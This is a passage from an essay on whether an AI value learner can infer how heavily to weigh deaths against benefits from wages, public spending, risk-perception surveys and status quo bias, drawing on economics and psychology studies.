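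Logging is a harder case. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the 2023 workplace death rate at about 99 per 100,000 for American loggers and 3.5 for all workers, yet a typical logger earns about as much as a typical American worker. The extra risk should be worth nearly $14,000 a year at the Department of Transportation's VSL. We can't tell from their pay and death rate whether loggers get this premium, and would earn around $36,000 in a safe job, or live in places with hardly any other work and get no premium.

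Pay may not follow risk closely if workers don't act as though they have comparable jobs to go to, as Conversable Economist's *Do riskier jobs get correspondingly higher pay* (2021) explains. Bender and Mridha tested this with American survey data in *The Effect of Local Area Unemployment on Compensating Wage Differentials for Injury Risk* and found that high local unemployment lowers the premium for injury risk, sometimes by a lot. Two people who are equally afraid of getting hurt can therefore seem to value their safety very differently because one of them lives where jobs are scarce. In Economic Policy Institute's *Unequal workplace power deprives workers of the ability to protect themselves*, the former Labor Department lawyer Ann Rosenthal notes that Americans who quit to escape a danger such as COVID-19 lose their eligibility for unemployment insurance as well as their wages.

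Bargaining power is hard to separate from the lack of alternatives, but some evidence suggests it matters. Thaler and Rosen found a larger premium for union members. They thought unions might be using danger to get higher pay, while Kosters thought unions might know more about the risks. Workers with little power often have both low pay and high risk. Dorman and Boden give the example of the 1.5 million American nursing assistants, who are injured at more than twice the average rate and whose median pay is barely above the poverty level for a family of four.

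The same paper reports that Americans die from injuries at work at six times the British rate, and that the mix of industries doesn't explain the gap. Differences in how employers and regulators behave are a much more plausible explanation than American workers caring far less about staying alive, which we would have to believe if workers' exposure to risk showed their preferences.

Leaded petrol is the clearest case of people choosing a product whose harm fell on others. From the 1920s, refiners added a lead compound to petrol because it was a cheap way to stop engines from knocking. Motorists got a smoother engine for a few cents, and the lead went into the air that everyone breathed, including children, whose brains it harms most. This went on for half a century in the United States. When refiners used less lead in the late 1970s, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more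 than a third in about four years. An observer in 1970 would have seen a level of harm that had persisted for decades and millions of people freely buying the product, but the purchases showed only that drivers liked engines that ran well.

A mismatch between who chooses and who pays can also lead people to demand too much safety. Zeckhauser and Viscusi warn that this is likely when the people at risk don't share the cost of reducing that risk. The owner of a polluting factory will spend too little on filters, while the neighbours will ask for filters whatever they cost because someone else pays for them, so neither group's behaviour is a reliable basis for estimating λ.

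This is also a reason for caution about using wages to value clean air. In 2024, the EPA estimated that a stricter limit on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths a year by 2032, with net benefits of up to $46 billion. A person with asthma who lives near a motorway never negotiated over the risk. Scotton and Taylor (2010), in *Valuing Risk Reductions*, found that the wage premium differs even between kinds of fatal risk at work, and that the risk of homicide shouldn't be averaged with the others. Using a wage-based VSL may still be better than giving the deaths no value, which can happen when a comparison includes only dollar costs. But it is estimated from wages for risky jobs, not from choices made by the people who breathe the air.

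### Voluntary to what degree

Starr and many after him sorted risks into voluntary and involuntary. In *Bad Deaths* (1997), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the difference is a matter of degree. Nobody has to fly, yet people tend to call the risk of a plane crash involuntary because passengers can't do anything about it once they are in the air. Many residents of Los Angeles could escape its smog by moving somewhere cleaner if they were willing to give up their jobs and friends, yet people call that risk involuntary too. Sunstein thought that when people call a risk involuntary, they often mean that those who face it don't know about it or that avoiding it would require a large sacrifice.

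Sunstein also suspected that calling a risk "voluntary" hides judgements about its purpose. Firefighters and skydivers both take their risks voluntarily, but most people would spend more public money on protecting firefighters. If he is right, an analyst who finds that society tolerates more risk when it is "voluntary" may partly be measuring which activities society admires.

The cost of avoiding a risk is a more useful measure than the label, because it limits what an observer can learn. Thaler and Rosen point out that if someone takes a known risk that a dollar would have removed, then removing it was worth less than a dollar to that person. In general, if a person stays exposed to a yearly risk of death p when getting away from it would cost C a year, all that follows is

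$$\text{VSL} < \frac{C}{p}$$

Suppose a worker's job carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of death each year. If an equally good safe job pays $500 less a year and the worker stays, the worker's value of a statistical life (VSL) is below $500,000, which is informative. If leaving would mean losing $20,000 a year, staying only shows that the VSL is below $20 million. Almost anyone might stay on those terms, even someone who hates the danger. For a child who can't leave, the cost of leaving, C, is infinite, so the observer learns nothing from the child staying.

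The formula still assumes that people know p. Thaler and Rosen applied their results to lap belts in cars, which at the time would have cut a typical person's yearly risk of dying in a crash from about 25 in 100,000 to 20 in 100,000. At $176,000 per life, this reduction was worth $8.80 a year, or 2.5 hours of an average man's wages. Over 500 trips, that time works out to 18 seconds a trip. Someone who would rather have the 18 seconds than the belt could therefore rationally leave it off. But a driver who had never seen these figures and felt sure of not crashing would also have left it off.

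### One life, many prices

Workers may have few choices, but legislatures have experts and budgets, so their decisions may show what society as a whole will pay to save a life. In 1987, the federal government let states raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles an hour, and most did. The economists Orley Ashenfelter and Michael Greenstone reasoned that these states "must have valued the travel hours they saved more than the fatalities incurred", and estimated that the time saved was worth about $1.5 million for each extra death.

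Gelman thinks this reads like a parody of economics, because states don't have values in that sense and a deal between legislators needn't match what the public wants. The history of the 55 mph limit supports his complaint. As Gelman recalls, the government introduced it in the 1970s to save fuel during the oil embargo, and only later promoted it with the slogan "55 saves lives". A system that learned from speed limits in 1980 would have mistaken a decision about saving fuel for a choice Americans had made about safety.

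Public decisions are also inconsistent with each other. If society had a single price for a life, it would adopt every measure that saves lives for less and reject every measure that costs more. Linnerooth reports a 1963 comparison by Carlson, in which the U.S. Air Force was spending $9 million for each death that ejection capsules in its B-58 bombers would prevent, while some highway measures could prevent a death for $1,099. In 1980, Graham and Vaupel surveyed 57 American lifesaving programmes and found striking differences in cost between programmes and between agencies. A workplace standard for the chemical acrylonitrile cost about $11 million per life saved, when government figures for the value of a statistical life ranged from $300,000 to $1 million.

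The largest collection is *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995), in which Tammy Tengs and colleagues compared 587 measures by their cost per year of life saved. Some saved more money than they cost, and others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. These figures make society look more inconsistent than it is, because the collection includes proposals that nobody carried out, and it is sensible for a government to reject a measure that costs $10 billion per year of life saved.

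A better defence of the spread is that people want more from safety measures than the largest number of lives saved. Linnerooth describes a planned power station with enough money for either scrubbers to clean its smoke or safety improvements for its workers. The smoke would put each neighbour at a small risk and the work would put each employee at a large one, but there are so many neighbours that the scrubbers would save more years of life. Someone who still chooses to protect the workers may do so because they think it unfair for a few people to carry so much of the danger, not because they are confused. Britain's radiation protection board took this view when it argued for spending more to prevent a given amount of radiation exposure if the people exposed were already getting high doses.

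Fairness of this kind could explain some of the Air Force's spending, since a government may owe more to pilots it sends into danger than to motorists. It is a much less convincing explanation for the spread as a whole. Tengs and colleagues found enormous differences within categories as well as between them, and two measures that protect similar people from similar chemicals can't differ much in fairness. Departing from the cheapest way to save lives also means that the same money saves fewer of them. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa told a congressional hearing that "numbers do count", and asked Linnerooth whether ignoring them amounted to murdering statistical lives.

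Even where the defence succeeds, it doesn't help much with inferring λ from public decisions. The spread may come from haphazard decisions, in which case there is no price to find. If it comes instead from concern about fairness or the kind of danger, there are many prices, and a system has to learn which one applies to each case. Judging by the medians, a system trained on toxic-substance measures would value a year of life about 150 times as highly as one trained on medicine.

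## What people say about the same risks

Step 3 of the argument is that people agree with existing levels of risk when asked. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein, Read and Combs used a questionnaire to ask them, because they doubted many of the assumptions behind Starr's use of accident records.

### A questionnaire about thirty risks

The 76 participants were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands. The questionnaire covered 30 activities and technologies, from skiing and home appliances to handguns and nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study for *What makes risk acceptable* and kept to the original wording as closely as they could, so their instructions are a good guide to what the original participants had to do.

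Some participants judged only how much each of the 30 activities benefits society, and the others judged only its risk of death. Each person ranked the activities, gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion. An activity that seemed five times as risky as the safest one would get 50.

Everyone then decided whether each activity's present risk was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be. A risk counted as acceptable if making the activity safer wouldn't be worth the cost of restricting or changing it. People who thought an activity was too risky also wrote down how many times safer it would have to be, and this number is the risk adjustment factor. The factor is 1 if the present risk is acceptable, and one half if the activity could be twice as risky. The researchers averaged everyone's factors and divided:

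$$\text{acceptable risk} = \frac{\text{perceived risk}}{\text{risk adjustment factor}}$$

For example, people in the later survey gave motor vehicles a risk score of 50 and an average factor of 7.9, so the acceptable risk is 6.3 (50 ÷ 7.9). Each person's safest activity had a score of 10. Taken literally, these scores imply that driving would be acceptable only if it were safer than anything on the list is now.

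On average, participants in 1978 judged that 15 of the 30 activities should be safer, 12 had an acceptable level of risk, and three could be riskier.

Perceived risk was barely related to perceived benefit. This counts against Starr's argument, because if society had already balanced the two, the riskier activities should have been the more beneficial ones. Acceptable risk, unlike present risk, was related to benefit. The correlation was 0.42 among people who had judged risks and 0.31 among those who had judged benefits, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Benefit therefore accounted for only 18 and 10 percent of the differences in acceptable risk (the squares of the correlations). With just 30 activities, chance alone produces a correlation stronger than 0.36 about one time in 20.

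Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reviewed this and later surveys in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. They agreed with Starr that people will put up with more risk from activities they see as highly beneficial. But they concluded that people weren't satisfied with how markets and regulators had balanced the risks and benefits. If so, existing risk levels show what people live with, and step 3 fails for about half of the list.

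### Dread and the unknown

Participants also rated each activity on nine characteristics. Four were whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether they can avoid harm through skill, whether the harm is immediate or delayed, and whether the risk is old or new. Two others were how well scientists understand the risk and how well the people who face it understand it. The last three were whether the risk kills people one at a time or in large numbers, how likely an accident is to be fatal, and whether people can think about the risk calmly or dread it.

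The ratings overlapped a lot. For instance, people who called a risk voluntary also tended to call it controllable and well known. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions that underlie many overlapping ratings, and found two, unknown risk and dread risk. Unknown risk is high for new technologies with delayed effects that people don't understand well. Dread risk is high for activities that could kill many people at once, that usually kill when something goes wrong, and that people fear instinctively. The two dimensions accounted for 80 percent of the variation in the ratings in 1978 and 84 percent in the later survey.

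X-rays and nuclear power both involve radiation, but people dread nuclear power much more. On scales from 1 to 7, Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants gave X-rays 2.5 for dread and 2.0 for the potential to kill many people at once, while they gave nuclear power 5.3 and 6.0. They also gave higher risk scores to activities whose dangers they thought were well understood, such as smoking and handguns, so unknown risks didn't necessarily seem more dangerous.

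In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared risk ratings from members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a business club and experts. The experts' ratings followed yearly deaths so closely that they apparently took "risk" to mean yearly deaths, while lay people's ratings followed them only moderately. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities, and the business club ranked it eighth. The experts thought it much less risky than any of the lay groups did.

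Some of this was a disagreement about facts. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. The Reactor Safety Study, an official assessment from the same decade, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths, with odds of about 2 million to one against it in a given year. But fear of disasters can't explain most of the other scores, because few of the 30 activities could cause one.

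People also care about what an accident reveals. Slovic and his colleagues asked 21 women to rate ten imaginary accidents. Their ratings of suffering and grief closely followed the number of people killed. But how worried they would be, and how much effort they thought should go into preventing a repeat, depended on how much they would learn from the accident. A bus skidding on ice reveals little about other buses, but if a new model of car crashes because of badly designed steering, everyone who owns that model is at risk.

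In a second study, 78 students rated how far a small accident in each of 30 activities would serve as a warning. These ratings were highest for activities high in both dread and unknown risk, such as nuclear reactors and DNA technology, and had a correlation of 0.94 with the students' ratings of how serious the accident was. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is a real example. It killed nobody immediately, but it led to stricter regulation and higher costs for the whole industry.

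So people can judge two activities with equal death rates to be very different risks. If a system took λ from road deaths and applied it to a nuclear reactor, it would ignore nearly everything that made reactors seem different to these people. It's less clear which of those differences the system should respect. Spending more on the faulty steering is sensible even for someone who cares only about deaths, because the first crash is evidence that more will follow. Giving weight to dread is more controversial. Slovic, in *The Risk Game*, argues that public concern isn't just ignorance, and that people are sensitive to qualities that technical assessments leave out.

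Slovic's defence works better for some answers than for others. The League's members estimated that smoking killed 6,900 people a year, according to figures from the original research reprinted in the teaching materials *Lesson 2 Background Notes*. The technical estimate was 150,000. Someone who is content with the present risk of smoking but believes it kills 6,900 people a year hasn't endorsed 150,000 deaths.

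### The same questions in 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber gave the questionnaire to 83 American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. They dropped eight who clearly weren't reading the instructions. The remaining 75 ranked the 30 activities by risk and by benefit in nearly the same order as the League had, but they were much more content with the levels of risk.

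| | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Should be safer | 50% | 25.8% |
| Acceptable at present | 40% | 66.4% |
| Could be riskier | 10% | 7.7% |
| Correlation of acceptable risk with benefit, people who had judged risks | 0.42 | −0.19 |
| The same, people who had judged benefits | 0.31 | −0.12 |

The 2013 data no longer showed the weak link between acceptable risk and benefit, as both correlations were too close to zero to indicate a relationship in either direction. In 1978, the riskier an activity seemed, the more people wanted it to be safer (correlations of 0.66 and 0.75), but in 2013 this relationship was also too weak to distinguish from chance. Handguns had the highest risk score on the list, 77, and a risk adjustment factor of about 1.

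The results may have shifted because the two surveys asked different kinds of people. The original researchers described the League as "a generally liberal, environmentally minded group", and its members may have had unusually strict standards. The 2013 participants also leaned liberal (52 percent were Democrats, compared with 31 percent of the country), but they were more diverse in other respects. The business club's relaxed view of pesticides and nuclear power also shows that survey results can depend heavily on whom researchers ask.

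Fox-Glassman and Weber think it more likely that the products and activities had become safer. The share of Americans who smoked fell from 34 percent in 1978 to 19 percent in 2011, and gun deaths fell from 16 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 10.4 in 2011. If people's standards stayed the same and the risks fell to levels they accepted, society was correcting its errors much as Starr described, which would support step 3. But this explanation doesn't fit every item. American road deaths per mile fell by about two-thirds between 1978 and 2013, and people still wanted driving to be several times safer.

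People may also have changed their standards, perhaps because they had grown used to the risks. If so, their answers can't independently confirm that the levels are right, because living with those levels helped shape their answers.

Another possible explanation, which Fox-Glassman and Weber don't raise, is that "acceptable" was the quickest answer. Respondents who picked "too risky" or "could be riskier" had to enter a number, while those who picked "acceptable" could move on. The survey took about 90 minutes and paid $3. Even some careful readers may have chosen the easier answer when they had no strong opinion, and people who do such tasks for money have more reason to do this than League members with an interest in public affairs.

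The two surveys are too small and too different to settle which explanation is right. But the later one weakens the common claim that people find present risks unacceptably high for most activities, which Slovic and his colleagues called a "consistent result." In 2013, people said this in only about a quarter of their judgments, or roughly eight activities out of 30. A defender of step 3 can fairly point out that, for most of the activities listed, people's stated views matched the risks they lived with.

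That agreement is less useful to a value learner than it might seem. The argument works only if people accept the harm in exchange for the benefit, and the 2013 answers show no sign that people tolerated more risk from more beneficial activities. The answers also conflict with behaviour on driving, the argument's usual starting point. Only police work and skiing had higher risk adjustment factors than motor vehicles, whose factor was 7.9 among people who had judged risks and 4.7 among those who had judged benefits. If these factors apply to actual death rates, the harm budget for the same-day delivery service should be one or two deaths a year instead of ten.

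Using that smaller number would also be unwise, as the answers on skiing show. The people who had judged risks gave skiing a factor of 12.1. The researchers used a geometric mean, which reduces the effect of very large answers, and counted each answer of "acceptable" as 1. If half the group had answered that way, the other half would have had to ask, on average, for skiing to be about 150 times safer. Dividing by 12.1 gives skiing an acceptable risk of 2.4. The acceptable risk for smoking, which they rated as about twice as risky, is 59.

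A designer who treated these figures as endorsed values would have to conclude that people accept 25 times as much risk from cigarettes as from skiing, even though participants rated smoking the least beneficial activity. Perhaps participants could imagine safer ski slopes but not a safe cigarette. If so, the factor partly measures how easy a risk seems to fix rather than how much of it people would accept.

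### How far to trust the answers

The questionnaire told people to weigh extra safety against its cost, but it didn't give them the cost. Someone could ask for skiing to be 12 times safer without knowing whether that would require better bindings or closing half the mountain. Because people gave nothing up by asking for more safety, their answers should lean towards too much caution. That makes it more striking that in 2013 they judged the present risk acceptable in two-thirds of cases.

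People may also have had no view on these risks before anyone asked. Each participant in the 2013 study made 330 judgments: 30 about risk or benefit, 30 about acceptability and 270 about the nine characteristics. The instructions described this as "a difficult, if not impossible, task". Few people have a settled opinion about how risky food colouring ought to be. Psychologists call a preference "constructed" when people work it out during the interview, using whatever comes to mind, instead of reporting one they already had.

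Experiments suggest that people judge a technology's risks and benefits partly by their general feeling about it. In 2000, Finucane and colleagues found that when people learned a technology was riskier, they also lowered their estimate of its benefits, and when they learned it was more beneficial, they thought it was less risky. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues reported the same strong negative relationship between judgments of risk and benefit in two much larger studies of three technologies. People had no logical reason to connect the two, since being dangerous doesn't make a power station produce less electricity.

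*The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokolowska and Rey, 2025), the newest replication of the 1978 survey, supports the same conclusion. In it, 382 people rated both the risks and the benefits of 24 activities, including nine connected with newer concerns such as global warming and fake news. Within individuals' answers, perceived risk and perceived benefit had a very strong inverse relationship. The earlier surveys couldn't easily reveal this because each person rated only risk or only benefit, and the researchers then compared averages.

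This is worse for value learning than random error. To learn a tradeoff, a system needs cases in which people weigh a large risk against a large benefit. People who think risky things have few benefits will rarely report such cases. If they rate risk and benefit separately, both ratings may measure the same overall feeling.

However, some changes to the procedure had little or no effect on the answers. In the 2013 survey, participants who had just thought about benefits gave, on the whole, about the same risk adjustment factors as those who had just thought about deaths. Fox-Glassman and Weber also shuffled the order of the activities and found no effect.

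The wording of a question may matter more. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants were told that a disease threatened to kill 600 people. Most preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 to a gamble that might save everyone or no one. When the same certain outcome was described as 400 deaths, most preferred the gamble. Gaines, a political scientist, reports that an attempt to repeat the experiment during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the scenario was no longer far-fetched, did not reproduce this result. Other attempts from the same period did, so it is unclear when such effects occur. A designer who relied on survey answers would have to ask each question both ways and decide what to do when the answers differ.

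People's answers can also be insensitive to numbers. In the survey of imaginary accidents, the number of people killed had no relation to how worried the women would be or how much effort they wanted to put into prevention. This makes sense if they were thinking about what the accident revealed. But a system that used those ratings to learn how bad deaths are would rate ten deaths as no worse than one.

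Much of this evidence is thin. In June 2022, Chambers approved a plan by Frank and Feldman to repeat part of the 1978 study with the analysis fixed in advance (Chambers, 2022, *Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits*). Chambers was acting for Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviews studies before researchers collect the data. One reviewer, Toby Wise, remarked that nobody had yet made an attempt with enough data to detect the effect reliably or with methods registered beforehand. Another reviewer, Fox-Glassman, wished that she and Weber had taken such a systematic approach.

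Wise also pointed out that recruiting more people can't make up for a short list of activities. The original analysis averages everyone's answers, so each activity is a single data point however many people rate it. The older studies have the same limit. If the true correlation between acceptable risk and benefit were 0.42, a survey of 30 activities would still give a statistically insignificant result about a third of the time. Chance might explain a weak positive correlation in 2013, but it less plausibly explains two slightly negative ones.

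People also differ more than averages show. Slovic and his colleagues reanalyzed the answers of 95 lay people and found that, across activities, average perceived risk had a correlation of 0.81 with the average wish for less risk. When they compared individuals on one activity at a time, the typical correlation was only 0.43. Sokolowska and Rey likewise found the dread and unknown dimensions clearly in group averages, but only modest support for them in individual answers. An AI system that serves one person can't assume that the person weighs risks the way the average does.

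### The objection that the question is wrong

In 1982, a dispute about this research took up most of an issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected that the research treated fear of technology as something that happens in individual minds. They thought social processes had much more influence on which dangers a society worries about and which it ignores. On this view, a survey of League members in Oregon mainly records the League's concerns, and a different organisation would have produced different fears in its members.

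Harry Otway, who had refitted Starr's curves seven years earlier, and Thomas argued that the public debate was about whether the institutions making the decisions were legitimate, and about who got the benefits and who got the hazards, rather than about risk.

Suppose the neighbours of a chemical plant tell an interviewer that it should be ten times safer. They may really be angry that a distant company chose the site without consulting them and sends the profits elsewhere. A risk adjustment factor of 10 would record that anger as a wish for more safety, and a system that learned from it might spend heavily on better valves without making the neighbours any happier.

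Slovic and his colleagues replied that knowing how people think about risk is useful for policy even if it can't settle every question, and that research like theirs can challenge political assumptions as well as reinforce them. The surveys support this reply, since respondents thought half of present risks should be lower, which did not reassure the people in charge of those risks. They had also shown that experts and the public often mean different things by "risk", which makes it harder for officials to dismiss opponents as ignorant.

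The two sides later moved closer together. The National Academies listed Slovic alongside Douglas, Wildavsky and Otway among writers who question whether risk is a measurable physical quantity. But if Otway and Thomas were even partly right about the neighbours, the neighbours' number should come with an interview about what they object to and what would change their minds.

Some researchers have hoped that people would at least agree about very low and very high risks. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a 2021 report, cites some evidence that people aren't seriously concerned about a yearly risk of one in a million, and that most find a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100 unacceptable. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, reviewed the search for a "socially acceptable" threshold and doubted that anyone could identify one. The risk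 of dying on American roads in 2025 was about 1 in 9,000, which falls between those extremes.

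## Preference for the present state of things

Step 4 of the argument is that people would choose the same levels of risk from a different starting point. Nobody can test this by raising one population with American roads and another with half the deaths and slower journeys, then offering each group the other's roads. But researchers have run smaller versions of this test, and people often prefer whichever option they already have. If they prefer it because it is the present state of things, they show status quo bias.

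### Dividing a safety budget

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire in which they played decision makers. In one question, a national commission had to divide its research budget between safer cars and safer highways. The longest form of the question had four possible splits. Some students read a neutral version that presented all four as new options. Others read that the commission already used one of the splits and could keep it or change it. The current split varied from student to student.

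| Share for cars and highways | Chose it when it was the current split | Chose it in the neutral version | Chose it when another split was current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–30 | 52% | 18% | 16% |
| 60–40 | 37% | 21% | 6% |
| 50–50 | 32% | 21% | 24% |
| 30–70 | 54% | 39% | 28% |

The groups were small (the 18 percent is five students out of 28), but most of the other questions showed the same pattern. Samuelson and Zeckhauser summed it up in an equation. If N is the share of people who choose an option in the neutral version, the share who choose it when it is the status quo is about

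$$0.17 + 0.83N$$

and the share who choose it when something else is the status quo is about 0.83N. It is as if one student in six simply kept the current option and the rest ignored it.

In another question, students divided water between a town and its farmers during a drought. They gave the town 153,000 acre-feet on average if the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 if the previous commissioner had given it 300,000. A difference of 200,000 in the starting point therefore changed the average choice by 47,000, about a quarter as much. If people treat road deaths the same way, the present level of deaths depends partly on what they want and partly on what they had before, and an observer who sees only one society can't separate the two.

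In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions in two rounds, with 311 and 316 Americans, and registered their plans in advance. They calculated that the original comparisons had, on average, only a 57 percent chance of detecting effects of the size reported. The bias appeared again in three of the four questions, most strongly in the one about the safety budget, but mostly disappeared when people chose the colour of a new car.

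### The options people had lived with

Hartman, Doane and Woo's survey of Californian electricity customers, described in *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006), comes closer to the swap imagined in step 4. One group of customers had a much more reliable supply than the other, and both groups chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with the more reliable supply, 60.2 percent preferred their current service, and 5.7 percent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3 percent preferred their current service, and 5.8 percent preferred the more reliable one.

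The two groups may really have had different needs. Someone who has lived through many power cuts may own a generator, so another cut does less harm. But an observer who inferred the value of a reliable supply from either group alone would have badly misjudged its value to the other.

A 1993 study of car insurance, cited by Xiao and colleagues, found a similar result. Drivers in Pennsylvania started with a full right to sue and could give up part of it for a lower premium. Drivers in New Jersey started with a limited right and could pay more for the full one. In Pennsylvania, 75 percent of drivers kept the full right, while only 20 percent of those in New Jersey bought it.

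Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied real health insurance choices at Harvard. The traditional Blue Cross plan attracted 9.8 percent of the staff who enrolled in 1986, but 31 percent of everyone else still had it. New staff were younger, which explains some of the gap, but among people of similar age, long-standing members were two to four times as likely as newcomers to have the plan. Only 3 or 4 percent of staff switched plans in a typical year.

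### Reasons for staying put

Some reasons for keeping what one has are rational. The clearest is the loss that changing can cause. A commuter who bought a house 40 miles from work because the roads were fast would lose a lot if they became slow, so voting against slower roads would be sensible. But this doesn't justify step 4. If the roads had been slow from the start, the same person might have bought a house five miles from work and been just as happy, with a lower risk of dying on the commute.

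Loss aversion is the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, describe an economist who bought Bordeaux at $10 a bottle. When the wine later reached $200 at auction, the economist would neither sell a bottle at that price nor buy another. On the roads, lowering speeds loses time and gains safety, while raising them does the reverse. People who feel the loss more strongly in both cases will reject both changes. Loss aversion is one cause of status quo bias but probably not the only one, since the bias also appeared in the budget question, which described no gains or losses.

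People with omission bias prefer a harm that results from doing nothing to a smaller harm that results from acting. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a vaccine against a disease that kills 10 in 10,000 children. Many were unwilling to vaccinate a child even if the vaccine would kill far fewer children than the disease. They feared causing a death themselves, but an observer might conclude that they feared the vaccine more than the disease.

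Omission bias and status quo bias are easy to confuse because doing nothing usually preserves the status quo. But when a speed limit will expire on Friday unless legislators renew it, status quo bias favours renewing it, while omission bias favours letting it lapse. Xiao and colleagues cite some evidence that the two biases operate independently.

Regret can have a similar effect. Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that most parents would not consider leaving a sleeping baby alone at home during a 15-minute errand by car. Many would take the baby along, although the car is arguably ten times as dangerous as the crib. The parents would feel far more guilt if the baby died in a fire at home than if it died in a crash. A system that learned from these trips could underestimate how much parents care about their babies' safety.

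People can also come to want what is available to them. The philosopher Jon Elster called such preferences adaptive, and illustrated them with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen worried that very deprived people learn to expect little and so report few complaints. He cited a survey from 1944, the year after a famine in Bengal, in which widows reported much less ill health than widowers, although widows were generally worse off.

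Beliefs can adapt as well. Samuelson and Zeckhauser mention interviews with people who had worked for years with benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. Many denied that their jobs were unusually dangerous, even though information about the danger was freely available.

Adaptation is a harder problem for value learning than status quo bias. If people keep an option only because it is the current one, a designer can hide which option is current and ask again. This won't work if living with the option has changed what they want. After long reflection, people might sincerely endorse whichever roads they grew up with, whether those were American roads or slower, safer ones.

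### One more injury in 10,000

In *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987) tested how people's starting point affects the value they put on risk. Interviewers questioned more than 1,500 shoppers at a mall and a hardware store in Greensboro, North Carolina. They showed each shopper a made-up brand of either insecticide, at $10 a bottle, or toilet cleaner, at $2, and told them that such products caused two kinds of injury, each at a rate of 15 per 10,000 bottles. Parents of young children heard about child poisoning and one other injury, while everyone else heard about two injuries that didn't involve children.

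Parents told the interviewers they would pay an average of $1.84 extra for an insecticide that caused five fewer injuries of each kind per 10,000 bottles. The interviewers also asked what discount people would want on a bottle that caused one more injury of each kind. Sixty-eight percent of the parents wouldn't take the more dangerous insecticide at any price, even if someone paid them to use it. The rest wanted an average of $3.19 off.

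Dividing the money by the change in probability gives the harm weight, λ, in dollars for one injury of each kind:

$$\lambda_{\text{decrease}} = \frac{1.84}{0.0005} = 3{,}680 \qquad \lambda_{\text{increase}} = \frac{3.19}{0.0001} = 31{,}900$$

The other groups' answers give the same kind of gap.

| Product and injuries | λ for a decrease in risk | λ for an increase, among those who named a price | Refused at any price |
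|---|---|---|---|
| Insecticide: inhalation and skin poisoning | $2,080 | $28,600 | 77% |
| Insecticide: inhalation and child poisoning | $3,680 | $31,900 | 68% |
| Toilet cleaner: gassing and eye burns | $1,300 | $55,200 | 62% |
| Toilet cleaner: gassing and child poisoning | $1,980 | $12,800 | 74% |

These figures probably understate the gap, because the averages for an increase leave out everyone who refused. On the other hand, the decrease was five times as large as the increase, and people pay less per injury as reductions get larger. But this can't explain the whole gap, because even if the parents would have paid the whole $1.84 to prevent just the first injury of each kind, they wanted $3.19 to accept one more. The same is true of the other three groups.

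A refusal at any price doesn't have to mean that λ is infinite. Most of these shoppers had presumably driven to the store, accepting some risk for convenience. Some may have suspected that a manufacturer willing to sell a more dangerous product was hiding something worse. Viscusi and colleagues also suggest that people may not see an increase and a decrease of the same size as equal changes in their own risk. In that case they might apply the same λ to both changes but misjudge the probability of each.

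The harm weight varied even among decreases. The parents would pay $1.84 to go from 15 injuries of each kind per 10,000 bottles to ten, another $0.54 to go from ten to five, and $5.71 more to eliminate the last five. These amounts correspond to harm weights of $3,680, $1,080 and $11,420. Economic theory can explain why the second step was worth less than the first, but not why the last was worth so much more. People seem to pay extra for the certainty of no risk.

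Suppose a system shops for these parents and uses λ for a decrease in risk when it considers a safer bottle and λ for an increase when it considers a more dangerous one. The safer of two insecticides costs $1 more and causes one fewer injury of each kind per 10,000 bottles. If the more dangerous bottle is in the cupboard, the system keeps buying it, because it values the extra safety at only 37 cents. If the safer bottle is in the cupboard, the system keeps buying that one, because the $1 saving is less than the $3.19 it would require to give up the extra safety. In both cases, the system repeats the parents' last purchase without settling how much safety is worth.

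The planner of the same-day delivery service faces this problem on a larger scale. The service would increase deaths, while much of the evidence about what people pay for safety comes from people reducing their risk, such as by buying a safer car. If the gap in the table also held for roads, a λ learned from car buyers would be at least six times too low to predict the public's reaction to the service.

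We can predict their reaction without knowing the right weight. Zeckhauser and Viscusi think people generally place too high a value on preventing increases in risk. Their standard is expected utility theory, which implies that the two figures should be nearly equal for very small changes. But the theory shows only that the two figures can't both be right. Someone has to decide which one people would stand by, because their choices alone won't settle it.

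### A stricter test for new things

Governments also treat increases and decreases in risk differently. In 1983, the lawyer Peter Huber described a double standard in American regulation. The maker of a new product, such as a drug or a pesticide, generally had to show that it was safe before selling it, while the regulator generally had to show that a product already in use was dangerous. Probably no agency today would license a new form of transport that its inventors expected to kill more than 30,000 Americans a year.

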